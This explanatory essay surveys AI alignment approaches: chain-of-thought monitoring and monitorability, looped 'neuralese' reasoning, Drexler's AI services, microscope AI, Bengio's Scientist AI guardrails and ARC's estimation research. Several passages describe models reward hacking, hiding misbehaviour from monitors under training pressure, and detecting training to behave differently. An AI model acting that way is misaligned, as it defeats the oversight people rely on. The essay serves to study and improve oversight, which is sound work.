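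METR tested the idea by giving models questions they couldn't otherwise answer, along with clues that gave the answers away. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) states that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that the model was using it. If a clue gave the answer as the result of the nine-step calculation, for example, the small network couldn't use it without writing 3 and then 76, and anyone who knew the clue would recognize those numbers.

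These results are consistent with Anthropic's. Anthropic's short hints test whether a model tends to report an influence, while METR's harder clues test whether it can use them without writing out its reasoning. METR's result is more relevant to dangers that require long planning, but it provides little evidence about harmful acts that take hardly any thought, such as deleting a file.

Hint tests also become less informative when a model rarely uses the hints. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used them much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. If a hint changes only three answers out of 1,000, researchers have only three chains of thought to examine. The essay with the professor example argues that such tests still mostly work on newer models.

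### Using the text to catch misbehaviour

A monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads an agent's chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. An incomplete explanation is enough if it lets the monitor notice a problem in time. Korbak and colleagues report that when models have exploited a flaw in a test or manipulated data, their reasoning has often shown it, in phrases such as "Let's hack". They recommend monitoring as an extra layer of safety and warn that a clean chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

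The text can also help people reconstruct an incident. Much of what investigators know about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face comes from the agents' chains of thought, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*.

How accurate a monitor has to be depends on what happens after it raises an alarm. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. This would exhaust a team that had to read every flagged case, but it might be acceptable if the response is to have the model try the step again, which takes little compute.

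Researchers have started to measure how well chains of thought suit this purpose, a property they call monitorability. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, divide it into legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same answer). They had a language model score both, and found high monitorability in several leading models of the time on difficult problems. They say this measures a model's default behaviour, and that developers should also test models that deliberately try to evade monitoring.

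OpenAI developed a larger set of tests. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, use three kinds of evaluation:

- An intervention test changes something in the task, such as adding a hint, and asks whether a monitor can tell from the text that the change affected the model.
- A process test asks whether the monitor can tell which method the model used to solve a problem.
- An outcome-property test asks whether the monitor can tell if the result has some feature, such as a fault in a program.

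OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. OpenAI later released much of the test material and added results for the full set to its reports on o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so that people could follow the trend across models.

A monitor that blocks a bad plan does not give the model a better goal. But monitoring works on very capable models today, while the sparse networks in which researchers traced individual circuits are not yet that capable.

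### Training that rewards the look of the reasoning

Reinforcement learning for a reasoning model usually scores the final answer. The chain of thought affects the score only by helping the model reach that answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that the chain of thought can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intention to misbehave. Ordinary replies are less revealing because training directly rewards the model for making them seem helpful and harmless.

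This changes if developers score the reasoning as well. They may have good reasons to, such as making it shorter and therefore cheaper, or keeping insults out of text that customers might read. But if a monitor deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating or merely stop mentioning it. The same problem arises with any readable sign that training penalises. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak cited work by Bowen Baker at OpenAI suggesting that using a monitor as a reward in training a model makes its reasoning harder to monitor.

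Some of the pressure on the reasoning is indirect. A model uses many of the same weights to write its reasoning and its answer, so training the answer to look good may change the reasoning too. Developers may also use the chain of thought to find a flaw in a training task, fix it and train again. Over many rounds, they may end up keeping models whose faults don't show in the reasoning. Even if nobody scores the reasoning, a lot of training on outcomes could make it drift away from normal English, since private shorthand earns the same reward as clear English. Korbak said in the talk that models already used some words in idiosyncratic ways, though it was unclear how much this hampered monitoring.

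In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that the company has tried not to supervise the reasoning process. It hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable, and secondarily to prevent competitors from copying it. But hiding the reasoning also prevents users from reporting problems in it.

Korbak and colleagues don't rule out training the reasoning. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that some ways of scoring each step could make a model substantially better aligned. If so, a small loss of monitorability might be worth accepting, but developers would need another way to check that the improvement was real.

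### Networks that loop instead of writing

A model's architecture limits how much reasoning it can do without writing it down, and a different architecture can raise that limit. In latent reasoning, a model carries intermediate results forward as internal numbers instead of words. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that researchers call this "neuralese" because people can't reliably read it.

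Korbak and colleagues cite two examples. Hao and colleagues (2024) built Coconut, which feeds the network's internal state back in as its next input instead of first choosing a word, as an ordinary model would. Geiping and colleagues (2025) used recurrent depth, in which the network runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Developers also call this a looped transformer.

Looping lets the small network finish the nine-step calculation with fewer notes. If it runs its layers $r$ times before each token, the limit becomes

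$$\text{dependent steps} \le r\,L\,(T+1)$$

| Times it runs the layers before each token | Dependent steps per token | Notes needed before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 |

All three versions answer 23. The last one writes only that number, so its text has no coverage in Emmons and colleagues' sense, although the answer is legible.

A token also carries much less information than a network's internal state can hold. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while an internal state of 5,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 80,000. The network may not use most of that capacity, but it doesn't have to discard everything that won't fit into one token.

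Developers have a financial reason to use loops. Understanding AI explains that a model that runs its 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory. It would still do about 200 layers' worth of arithmetic, so it would mainly save memory. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reports a much larger advantage, with looped transformers matching standard ones using 50% to 90% less computing power. His article names no study for this range, and it may not hold for the largest models. If it did, a developer who refused to use loops would pay two to ten times as much for computing power to get the same ability. Readable reasoning used to accompany better performance, but keeping it would then carry a substantial alignment tax.

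### How far the newest models have moved

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, uses some looping. The news site The Information reported this in September 2026, and OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model.

If that is right, and depth limits each pass, Astra still has to write down a lot. Doubling the depth can at most halve the tokens needed for a long chain of dependent steps, so a calculation that needed at least 1,000 tokens in GPT-4 would still need about 500. Short problems are affected more, since those that used to need a line or two of working may now need none.

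One independent test suggests that this group of problems is large. According to Understanding AI, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 succeeded half the time, Astra would succeed about 90% of the time. The test doesn't show how much of the difference comes from looping, because a model that has learned more can also do more in each pass.

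OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's monitorability had decreased relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Looping may explain only part of the broader trend. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) leaves open whether looped transformers have anything to do with hidden chains of thought. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for two reasons that don't depend on the architecture. First, as initial training improves, models are becoming much smarter without written reasoning. Second, models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

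The most recent evidence goes beyond one company's account of its own model. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that pre-release tests indicated that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. Kahn found that many of the experts who criticized OpenAI were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of the reasoning.

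Developers could keep part of the reasoning visible with a hybrid design that uses both loops and text. Pachocki also hopes to train monitors with direct access to both a network's internal numbers and its chain of thought. Such monitors could examine what happens inside the loops, but developers would need a way to confirm that the monitors' readings were correct.

It is easier to measure how much a model can do without text. Korbak and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, and the nine-step rule could be used for one. A developer picks a new starting number, allows the model to write only the final answer, and increases the number of steps until the model fails. If an extra loop moves the failure point from nine steps to 18, the developer knows roughly how much more reasoning of that kind the model can do without writing it down. A model might find a shortcut for one rule (this one starts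 to repeat after nine steps), so the developer would have to test many rules.

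## Systems that predict or serve without pursuing goals of their own

Developers monitor an agent's reasoning because the agent might be pursuing the wrong goal. Some researchers would rather build systems that have no lasting goals about the world. A translation program, for example, could be better at French than any person and still have no preference about what happens after it delivers the text.

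The usual argument that wrong goals are dangerous assumes that a system will pursue them through intermediate steps such as staying in existence and gathering resources. These steps help the system only if it still has something to achieve. Drexler (2019) used the orthogonality thesis to limit this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*. If a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, it can have a goal limited to a single task, which gives it little reason to outlast that task.

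### Large tasks as chains of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called his model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). People would get general intelligence from a growing collection of services, each doing one kind of task. The collection is general because one of its services is developing new services.

One of his examples of a large planning task is engineering design, which he argues divides into smaller tasks that don't need an agent. Suppose a town wants a greenhouse that can grow vegetables for 10,000 people through the winter. The work might go like this:

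| Service | What it receives | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The town council's answers to questions | A list of needs and limits |
| Design | The list | 500 possible designs |
| Simulation | One design and local weather records | Predicted harvest and heat use |
| Costing | One design and current prices | A range of likely costs |
| Criticism | The ten best designs | The faults in each |
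| Advice | The designs that survive and their predictions | Three options with costs, benefits and risks |

The council then picks an option. No service runs the whole project. The simulation service can't order glass, and the design service never receives the council's decision. Drexler argues that developers can limit what a service can do by restricting its information and resources, even if nobody understands the network inside. This approach requires much less understanding than MIRI's 2017 standard.

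If the simulation service can't handle a new kind of glass, the town needs a better simulator, and building one also takes a chain of tasks. One service collects measurements of the glass, another chooses a training method, a third trains the network, and a fourth tests it on measurements that weren't used in training. A person approves the result. Some services would improve the training methods, so AI could speed up AI research without any single agent rewriting itself. Drexler thought this was the most direct route to very fast progress, and that people could guide and monitor it from outside the main research loop without slowing it down.

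The advice service needs the most care, because a sufficiently persuasive adviser could make the council's decisions for it. If developers reward the service for a large harvest, it can get more reward by hiding the risks of the most productive design. Drexler instead proposed having it predict the results of each option, without rewarding it for the council's choice. But the town will build only one design, so a service whose predictions are scored against the real harvest could still score higher by steering the council towards whichever design is easiest to predict. Developers could avoid this by training it only on past projects. Drexler also warned that competition might favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

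### Learning from a network without using its answers

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger described microscope AI, Olah's idea for using a network without acting on its outputs. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger wrote the piece after long discussions with him but presented it as his own interpretation.

Researchers would train a network to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. In Olah's example, an ordinary user of Google Translate gets a translation, but someone with good enough interpretability tools would get the program's knowledge of languages. Similarly, a network trained on records from a thousand greenhouses might predict which seedlings will die. If researchers found that it relied on a combination of wet leaves and a rapid drop in temperature, growers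 could test this in an experiment and start watering earlier in the day, and the researchers could then delete the network.

A network used in this way has few opportunities to influence anyone, and the experiment would probably expose a false finding. But microscope AI needs better interpretability than any method described so far provides. The OpenAI researchers who traced circuits in sparse models already knew what each circuit was supposed to do, while someone using microscope AI has to recognise knowledge that no person has yet.

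Olah thought it might be possible to translate a whole network into code that people could understand, although the code might be as long as the kernel of the Linux operating system. If the code were 30 million lines long, a hundred reviewers reading 400 lines an hour would each need 750 hours, or less than five months of full-time work. Length alone is therefore not a decisive objection, but it is much less certain that a faithful translation exists.

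He also expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because stronger networks seemed to have clearer concepts. He expected them to then become harder to interpret as their concepts became alien to people. This would be a problem for microscope AI, because the most valuable discoveries would come from the networks that are hardest to interpret. Hubinger suggested that people with AI assistance might still be able to understand them.

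### A predictor that treats text as evidence

Scientist AI aims to make a predictor's answers trustworthy, whereas Microscope AI avoids using them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes building Scientist AI from two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, leads the work.

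The system does not commit to one theory. If $D$ is the data, its probability for a statement $y$ is

$$P(y \mid D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid T, D)$$

where $T$ runs over the theories. Suppose an agent wants to run a greenhouse heater at full power overnight. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the wiring is sound, in which case the chance of a fire is 0.1%. The other is that mice have damaged the wiring, in which case the chance is 50%. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. A system that used only the likelier theory would have reported 0.1%.

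A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes the design in more detail and calls the component that estimates probabilities the Predictor. Before training it, developers would sort the training text in a step called contextualization. Measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of programs enter the dataset as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a communication act, a record that someone said something. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company announcing that its product is safe. The dataset records only that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

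Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, and Bengio and colleagues worry that this training also gives the models human drives. The Predictor would instead learn to explain the text. Given a message in which someone begs to stay alive, it should infer that the writer wanted to live, without acquiring that aim itself.

For harder questions, another component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements that might help, such as "the seller tested this heater". The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and averages over them. People can read the statements to see what the answer depends on.

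The last main requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose, then plays badly on purpose to make his forecast come true. To keep the Predictor from learning to do the same, developers would train it on a fixed dataset. They could not choose between two versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release, because that might select the version that was better at influencing events. They could still add those outcomes to the data for a later training run.

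### Checking what an agent proposes to do

Ordinary program code, called the Scaffold, controls what happens to the Predictor's estimates. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%. Before releasing this number, the Scaffold obtains an estimate of the probability that doing so would cause harm. That estimate is 30%, which is far too high, so the Scaffold withholds the prediction.

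The same check could work on an agent's actions. The agent proposes to send a payment or delete a file, the Predictor estimates the risk, and the Scaffold allows or blocks the action. In the 2026 version, the Scaffold compares the probability of harm with the action, $p_1$, to the probability without it, $p_0$, and blocks the action if

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where people set the threshold $\alpha$. This measure is very sensitive to risks that were tiny to begin with:

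| Chance of harm without the action | Chance of harm with the action | Value compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 50% | 2.2 |

A threshold of 3 would block the first action but allow the third, which adds 400 times as much risk. Developers would probably want to limit $p_1$ as well.

The guardrail also has to understand what the agent is doing. When LawZero launched, TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quoted Bengio as saying the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. Monitoring the most advanced agents would therefore require paying for a second system about as capable as they are, which could be a large alignment tax.

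### What LawZero had produced by late 2026

In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts LawZero's initial funding at $40 million, while TRT World puts it at $30 million.

LawZero's main publications on the design so far are theoretical. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can affect the world). They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. The safety case, which followed in July, states what contextualization must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions, and that LawZero is now researching how to extend the design to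 agents.

LawZero has also published an experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal numbers while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered perfectly. Developers sometimes use one of these disturbances during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently. This finding is relevant to present systems, but the experiment doesn't test Scientist AI.

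In July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. As of November, according to Be Giant, LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. There was still no public Scientist AI to compare with an ordinary model.

### How a loop turns a predictor into an agent

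The easiest way to defeat all three designs is to add an agent on purpose. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) describes a simple reward-maximizing system that, like the earlier greenhouse planner, scores each possible action with a predictive model and performs the one with the highest score. A program that does this repeatedly makes even a perfectly honest predictor the core of an agent, as in Armstrong's argument about oracles.

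One reply is that the goal is then in ordinary code, where people can find and change it, as they could with the minus sign in the greenhouse program. Holtman suggests adding a filter that removes illegal actions before the program scores the rest, so that it cannot choose an illegal action, however large the reward. Bengio and colleagues likewise want any agency to be in code that people can audit.

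Both replies assume that the owner cooperates. They also become weaker as the program searches through more plans. Suppose the guardrail blocks 9,999 out of every 10,000 harmful plans. If an agent's search generates 100,000 profitable but harmful plans, about ten will get through, and the agent will choose among them if they score highest. A guardrail that works well on typical actions may fail on the ones a powerful search selects. Bengio and colleagues exclude both misuse and the safety of agents built on the Predictor from their guarantee.

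### Whether a predictor could acquire goals anyway

A network might also develop a goal-directed process without anyone adding a loop, if such a process helped it predict well. Bengio and colleagues accept that this could happen by accident and try to show that it is unlikely. Their main theorem has the form

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

To define $R$, they group possible Predictors by performance on the training objective and find the share of each group that would be dangerous even behind the guardrail. $R$ is the largest of these shares when the weights are random, and $C$ is the most by which training could multiply it. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make such Predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

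Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would require the guardrail to make many false judgements that fit together. If a plan needed 20 of them, and each had an independent 10% chance, all 20 would occur together only once in $10^{20}$ cases. But the errors might share a cause, and if one mistaken belief about wiring produced all 20, the probability of getting them all would be 10%. A hidden goal would be another shared cause, which the theorem is meant to cover, but the theorem does not cover mistakes due to a lack of data.

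In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. The earlier dispute about counting arguments is a reason for caution, because training can strongly favour rare solutions. The theorem at least allows for this by including $C$. Bengio and colleagues argue that $C$ is small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects.

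This argument depends heavily on contextualization. In the first stage of training, ordinary language models also learn from a fixed collection of text and aren't rewarded for what happens after they answer, yet they can still imitate people who lie or resist control. The Predictor is supposed to differ at this stage because it learns to explain those people, but this depends on the sorting step, which LawZero has not yet fully specified. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects more generally that the method would fall short in both theory and practice, and that a successful Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failures as agents.

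The Explainer offers some protection because it puts part of the reasoning into statements people can check. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might also encode beliefs that never appear in those statements.

Even a predictor without goals can change what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if people expect it to survive, but a 95% chance if they expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Either number would be accurate if published as the forecast, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which to publish. The 2025 proposal was to forecast what would happen in an imagined world where the AI has no influence. In the 2026 version, the Predictor estimates the effects of publishing each forecast, and the Scaffold chooses between them using a rule people have written, which here could be to prefer the forecast that leads to less harm.

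### Harm from combinations of harmless services

Drexler warned that even if no single agent controlled them, services could help people build dangerous agents, empower bad actors and make products addictive. He also said that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in the whole system needed further study.

Selection can give a combination of AI services a goal that none of them has individually. For example, an online shop might use one service to write advertisements, another to choose who sees them, and a third to set prices, none with the goal of exploiting compulsive buyers. But if the shop keeps whichever versions earn the most, after a few hundred rounds the combination may target those buyers with late-night advertisements and higher prices. Competition could have the same effect on predictors. Even if no training run rewards flattery, customers may keep buying from the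 company whose predictions happen to match what they want to hear.

Keeping the services separate does make some checks easier. The shop could have another company's service examine the advertisements, or forbid the pricing service to see who the customer is. Drexler argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and that people can easily disrupt it, for instance by using systems with different training and no shared history. Such measures would help if the services were colluding against the shop's owners, but not much if the owners liked the result. Bengio and colleagues leave the interaction of several Predictors to future work.

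### Whether agents will outcompete tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will tend to outperform systems that only answer questions. According to Hubinger, Olah mostly agreed and thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, but saw some hope if the leading group of developers were far enough ahead to use microscopes while working out how to align agents.

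Agents can work faster than tools. If a job takes 1,000 small decisions and a person needs five minutes to approve each one, approval alone takes about 83 hours. An agent can also run an experiment, look at the result and choose the next experiment immediately, while a tool can't continue until someone gives it more data.

Drexler replied that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value that services can't provide. He also thought competition gave people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. The town council in the earlier example might spend a month choosing a greenhouse, but the services could still produce and test all 500 designs at machine speed. His argument is persuasive for decisions that are few and slow, but less so for defending a computer network, where even a five-minute delay could be too long.

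Events since then have mostly supported Gwern's prediction about what companies would build. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on agents able to do almost any human task. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported Bengio's view that most leading laboratories were still betting on autonomous agents, under pressure to make immediate profits and cut costs. This counts against Drexler's claim that such agents would offer little extra value, but less against his broader model, which treats agents as one kind of service. A coding agent that fixes a bug and then stops is fairly close to what he described.

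Companies' shift to agents is not evidence that capable systems without goals can't be built. They would have made the same choice whether Scientist AI was impossible or just slower to build and harder to sell, and none has spent a comparable amount trying to build a Scientist AI. A better test would train a Scientist AI and an ordinary language model on the same data with the same computing power, then compare how accurate their forecasts are and how many of an agent's harmful actions each catches.

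## Whether ordinary trained networks can be aligned and understood

*Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) described two ways to reduce the alignment tax. Developers can choose algorithms that are easier to align, or they can find a way to align the algorithms they already use without making them much less capable. Formal proofs, new foundations, readable networks and predictors without goals are all examples of the first approach. The second would suit companies already committed to trained agents, since nobody would have to give up the most capable design.

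### Finding an aligned version of whatever works

Christiano calls AGI "prosaic" if it is built from known methods, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is the work of aligning such AGI. In 2016 he thought the chance that AGI would be prosaic was more than 10%. That looks low now, because ten years later the most capable systems are still neural networks trained by gradient descent.

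He thought researchers could start right away because they already knew roughly what the code for such a system would look like. Even if AGI needed new ideas, it would probably still use many of the same techniques, which would present the same difficulties.

He also answered MIRI, which thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. To show that nobody can align such a system, someone would have to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, which is about as hard as showing that nobody can break into a particular computer. And if MIRI was right, people badly needed to know, because they could not then hope to catch up on alignment after building AGI and would have to agree not to build it.

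Christiano compared his proposals with a hypothetical AI system designed without regard for safety. One network predicts what the system will observe after each action, another predicts how highly people would score those observations, and a search looks for the actions with the best predicted score. An aligned version has to be nearly as capable, or developers will be tempted to use the original.

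The competitor would be dangerous even if every part worked as planned. Suppose it runs a greenhouse and people score what a camera shows them. Careful watering scores 7 out of 10, while taping a photograph of last year's crop over the lens scores 10. A powerful enough search will find the plan that uses the photograph. People could try to score the plan as well as the picture, but a capable system's plans may be too complicated for them to follow. Training might also produce a network that has some other goal and scores well only because it has learned what people want to see.

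Prosaic alignment does not assume that current methods are good enough. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, expects modern techniques to lead to severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough.

### Estimating a failure that nobody has seen

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple plan for making a trained model safe:

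1. Build a detector that reads the model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not.
2. Search for kinds of input on which the model is most likely to set off the detector.
3. Train the model to make catastrophe less likely on those inputs, and repeat.

A model smarter than the detector might fool it, which ARC treats as a separate problem. Also, random tests almost never find a very rare catastrophe, so the training program has nothing to correct.

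ARC hopes to get the probability from the structure of the network instead. In its example, the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and an analysis of the model has shown that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6}\times 10^{-6}\times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Learning this just by running the model would take about $10^{18}$ inputs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. The smaller number is enough only if the analysis is right. If a single fault triggered all three conditions together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

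The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that something similar is possible for every architecture. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, let $\pi$ be an explanation of its structure that is not much longer than the list of weights, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error that people will tolerate. In its first, simplified form, the principle holds that there is an estimator $G$ which takes no longer than running the network about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times and satisfies

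$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]$ is the network's true average output over all inputs, and $\mathrm{Var}_x$ is how much the output varies. The right-hand side is the average squared error of an estimate from $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator has to be as accurate as averaging the network's outputs on 10,000 random inputs, in the same time.

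An explanation could satisfy this version by simply containing the answer. ARC prevents this by making the estimator answer questions picked at random from a set so large that a short explanation can't list all the answers.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, it may never extrapolate from inputs it has checked to inputs it hasn't. Suppose a network reads 20 bits, and so has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the inputs it has checked and returns 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. If the network does always return 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator can't return 1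 until it has that explanation.

Refusing to generalise from samples would be silly in most of science. ARC refuses to do it for a network's behaviour because training has selected the weights to produce behaviour that looks good to people, and possibly to fool them, so good behaviour on a hundred tested inputs is weak evidence about the rest. Users' questions haven't been selected in this way, so ARC is content to learn from ordinary samples how often people ask for homework help.

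ARC requires only that the estimator match sampling, because some facts have no explanation. A network might depend on just 10 of its input bits and happen to return 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations. We can explain which 10 bits matter, but we then have to go through the combinations to find the percentage. ARC expects far better results on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

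People may never understand the explanation. ARC expects it to be about as long as the network, perhaps just as incomprehensible, and processed only by an algorithm. Developers could then learn that a model would cause a catastrophe once in $10^{18}$ inputs, and train it to lower that figure, without being able to say what any part of the model does. They would understand the system far less well than MIRI asked for in 2017, but it might still be aligned.

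### From random networks to trained ones

The best results so far are in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP is a plain network in which each neuron receives numbers from every neuron in the previous layer. The team gave each network random weights and estimated its average output without running any inputs through it.

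The average output of a one-layer network can be calculated with a formula. Suppose a neuron receives numbers that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, passes on the positive ones and replaces the negative ones with 0. Its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. If the network's output is three times this neuron's output minus that of another neuron of the same kind, its average is about 3 × 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.80.

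After the first layer, the numbers no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the algorithm carries forward a list of summary statistics called cumulants. The first are averages, the next describe how much the numbers vary and how they vary together, and later ones measure departures from the bell curve. A longer list gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a small enough error $\varepsilon$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of neurons in a layer. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers neurons that apply a polynomial to their input, but the experiments used the more common kind described above. In networks 256 neurons wide, the algorithm did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better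 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The algorithm was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. The team replaced the last step of some networks with a test of whether a number exceeded 3, and gave the algorithm about as much computing as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. The algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Random sampling with that budget would usually produce no such event, and always guessing zero would do better than sampling.

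Networks with random weights have learned nothing, so they have no goals or habits to find. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates in place of samples to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only while the weights are random. Making such estimates for trained networks, very deep networks and narrow networks remains an open problem.

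For trained networks, ARC plans to build the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it forms. It has good reason not to wait for the finished weights, since most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, studying them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC thinks that building the explanation should take about as much computing as the training itself. Doubling the computing would be a small alignment tax compared with the hundredfold or greater increase that today's sparse networks require. However, ARC's estimate is part of the conjecture, and nobody has measured it.

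One of ARC's researchers says the team has no non-trivial example of learned structure that it fully understands, and that he would treat continued failure to find one as a huge red flag. He also says the team has spent little time on what the finished system should be aligned to. I therefore consider the principle a serious research programme, but not yet evidence that ordinary networks can be aligned.

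### Tracing an answer through a working model

Other researchers want people to do the reading. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic was selling at the time. Its neurons are hard to read because each responds to many unrelated things, so the team worked with a substitute. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method, which goes roughly like this:

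1. Train a second set of 30 million artificial neurons, called features, to reproduce what the model's own neurons do. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them correspond to something a person can name.
2. Run a prompt through the model and record where the features fail to reproduce its numbers. These gaps stay in the analysis as errors that nobody can interpret.
3. Work backwards from the answer to find which features contributed to it, and drop those that made little difference. The result is an attribution graph.
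4. Group similar features by hand and label them.
5. Go back to the original model, strengthen or suppress the same features, and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin, so the model was not relying only on a memorized sentence. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut that operated alongside the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

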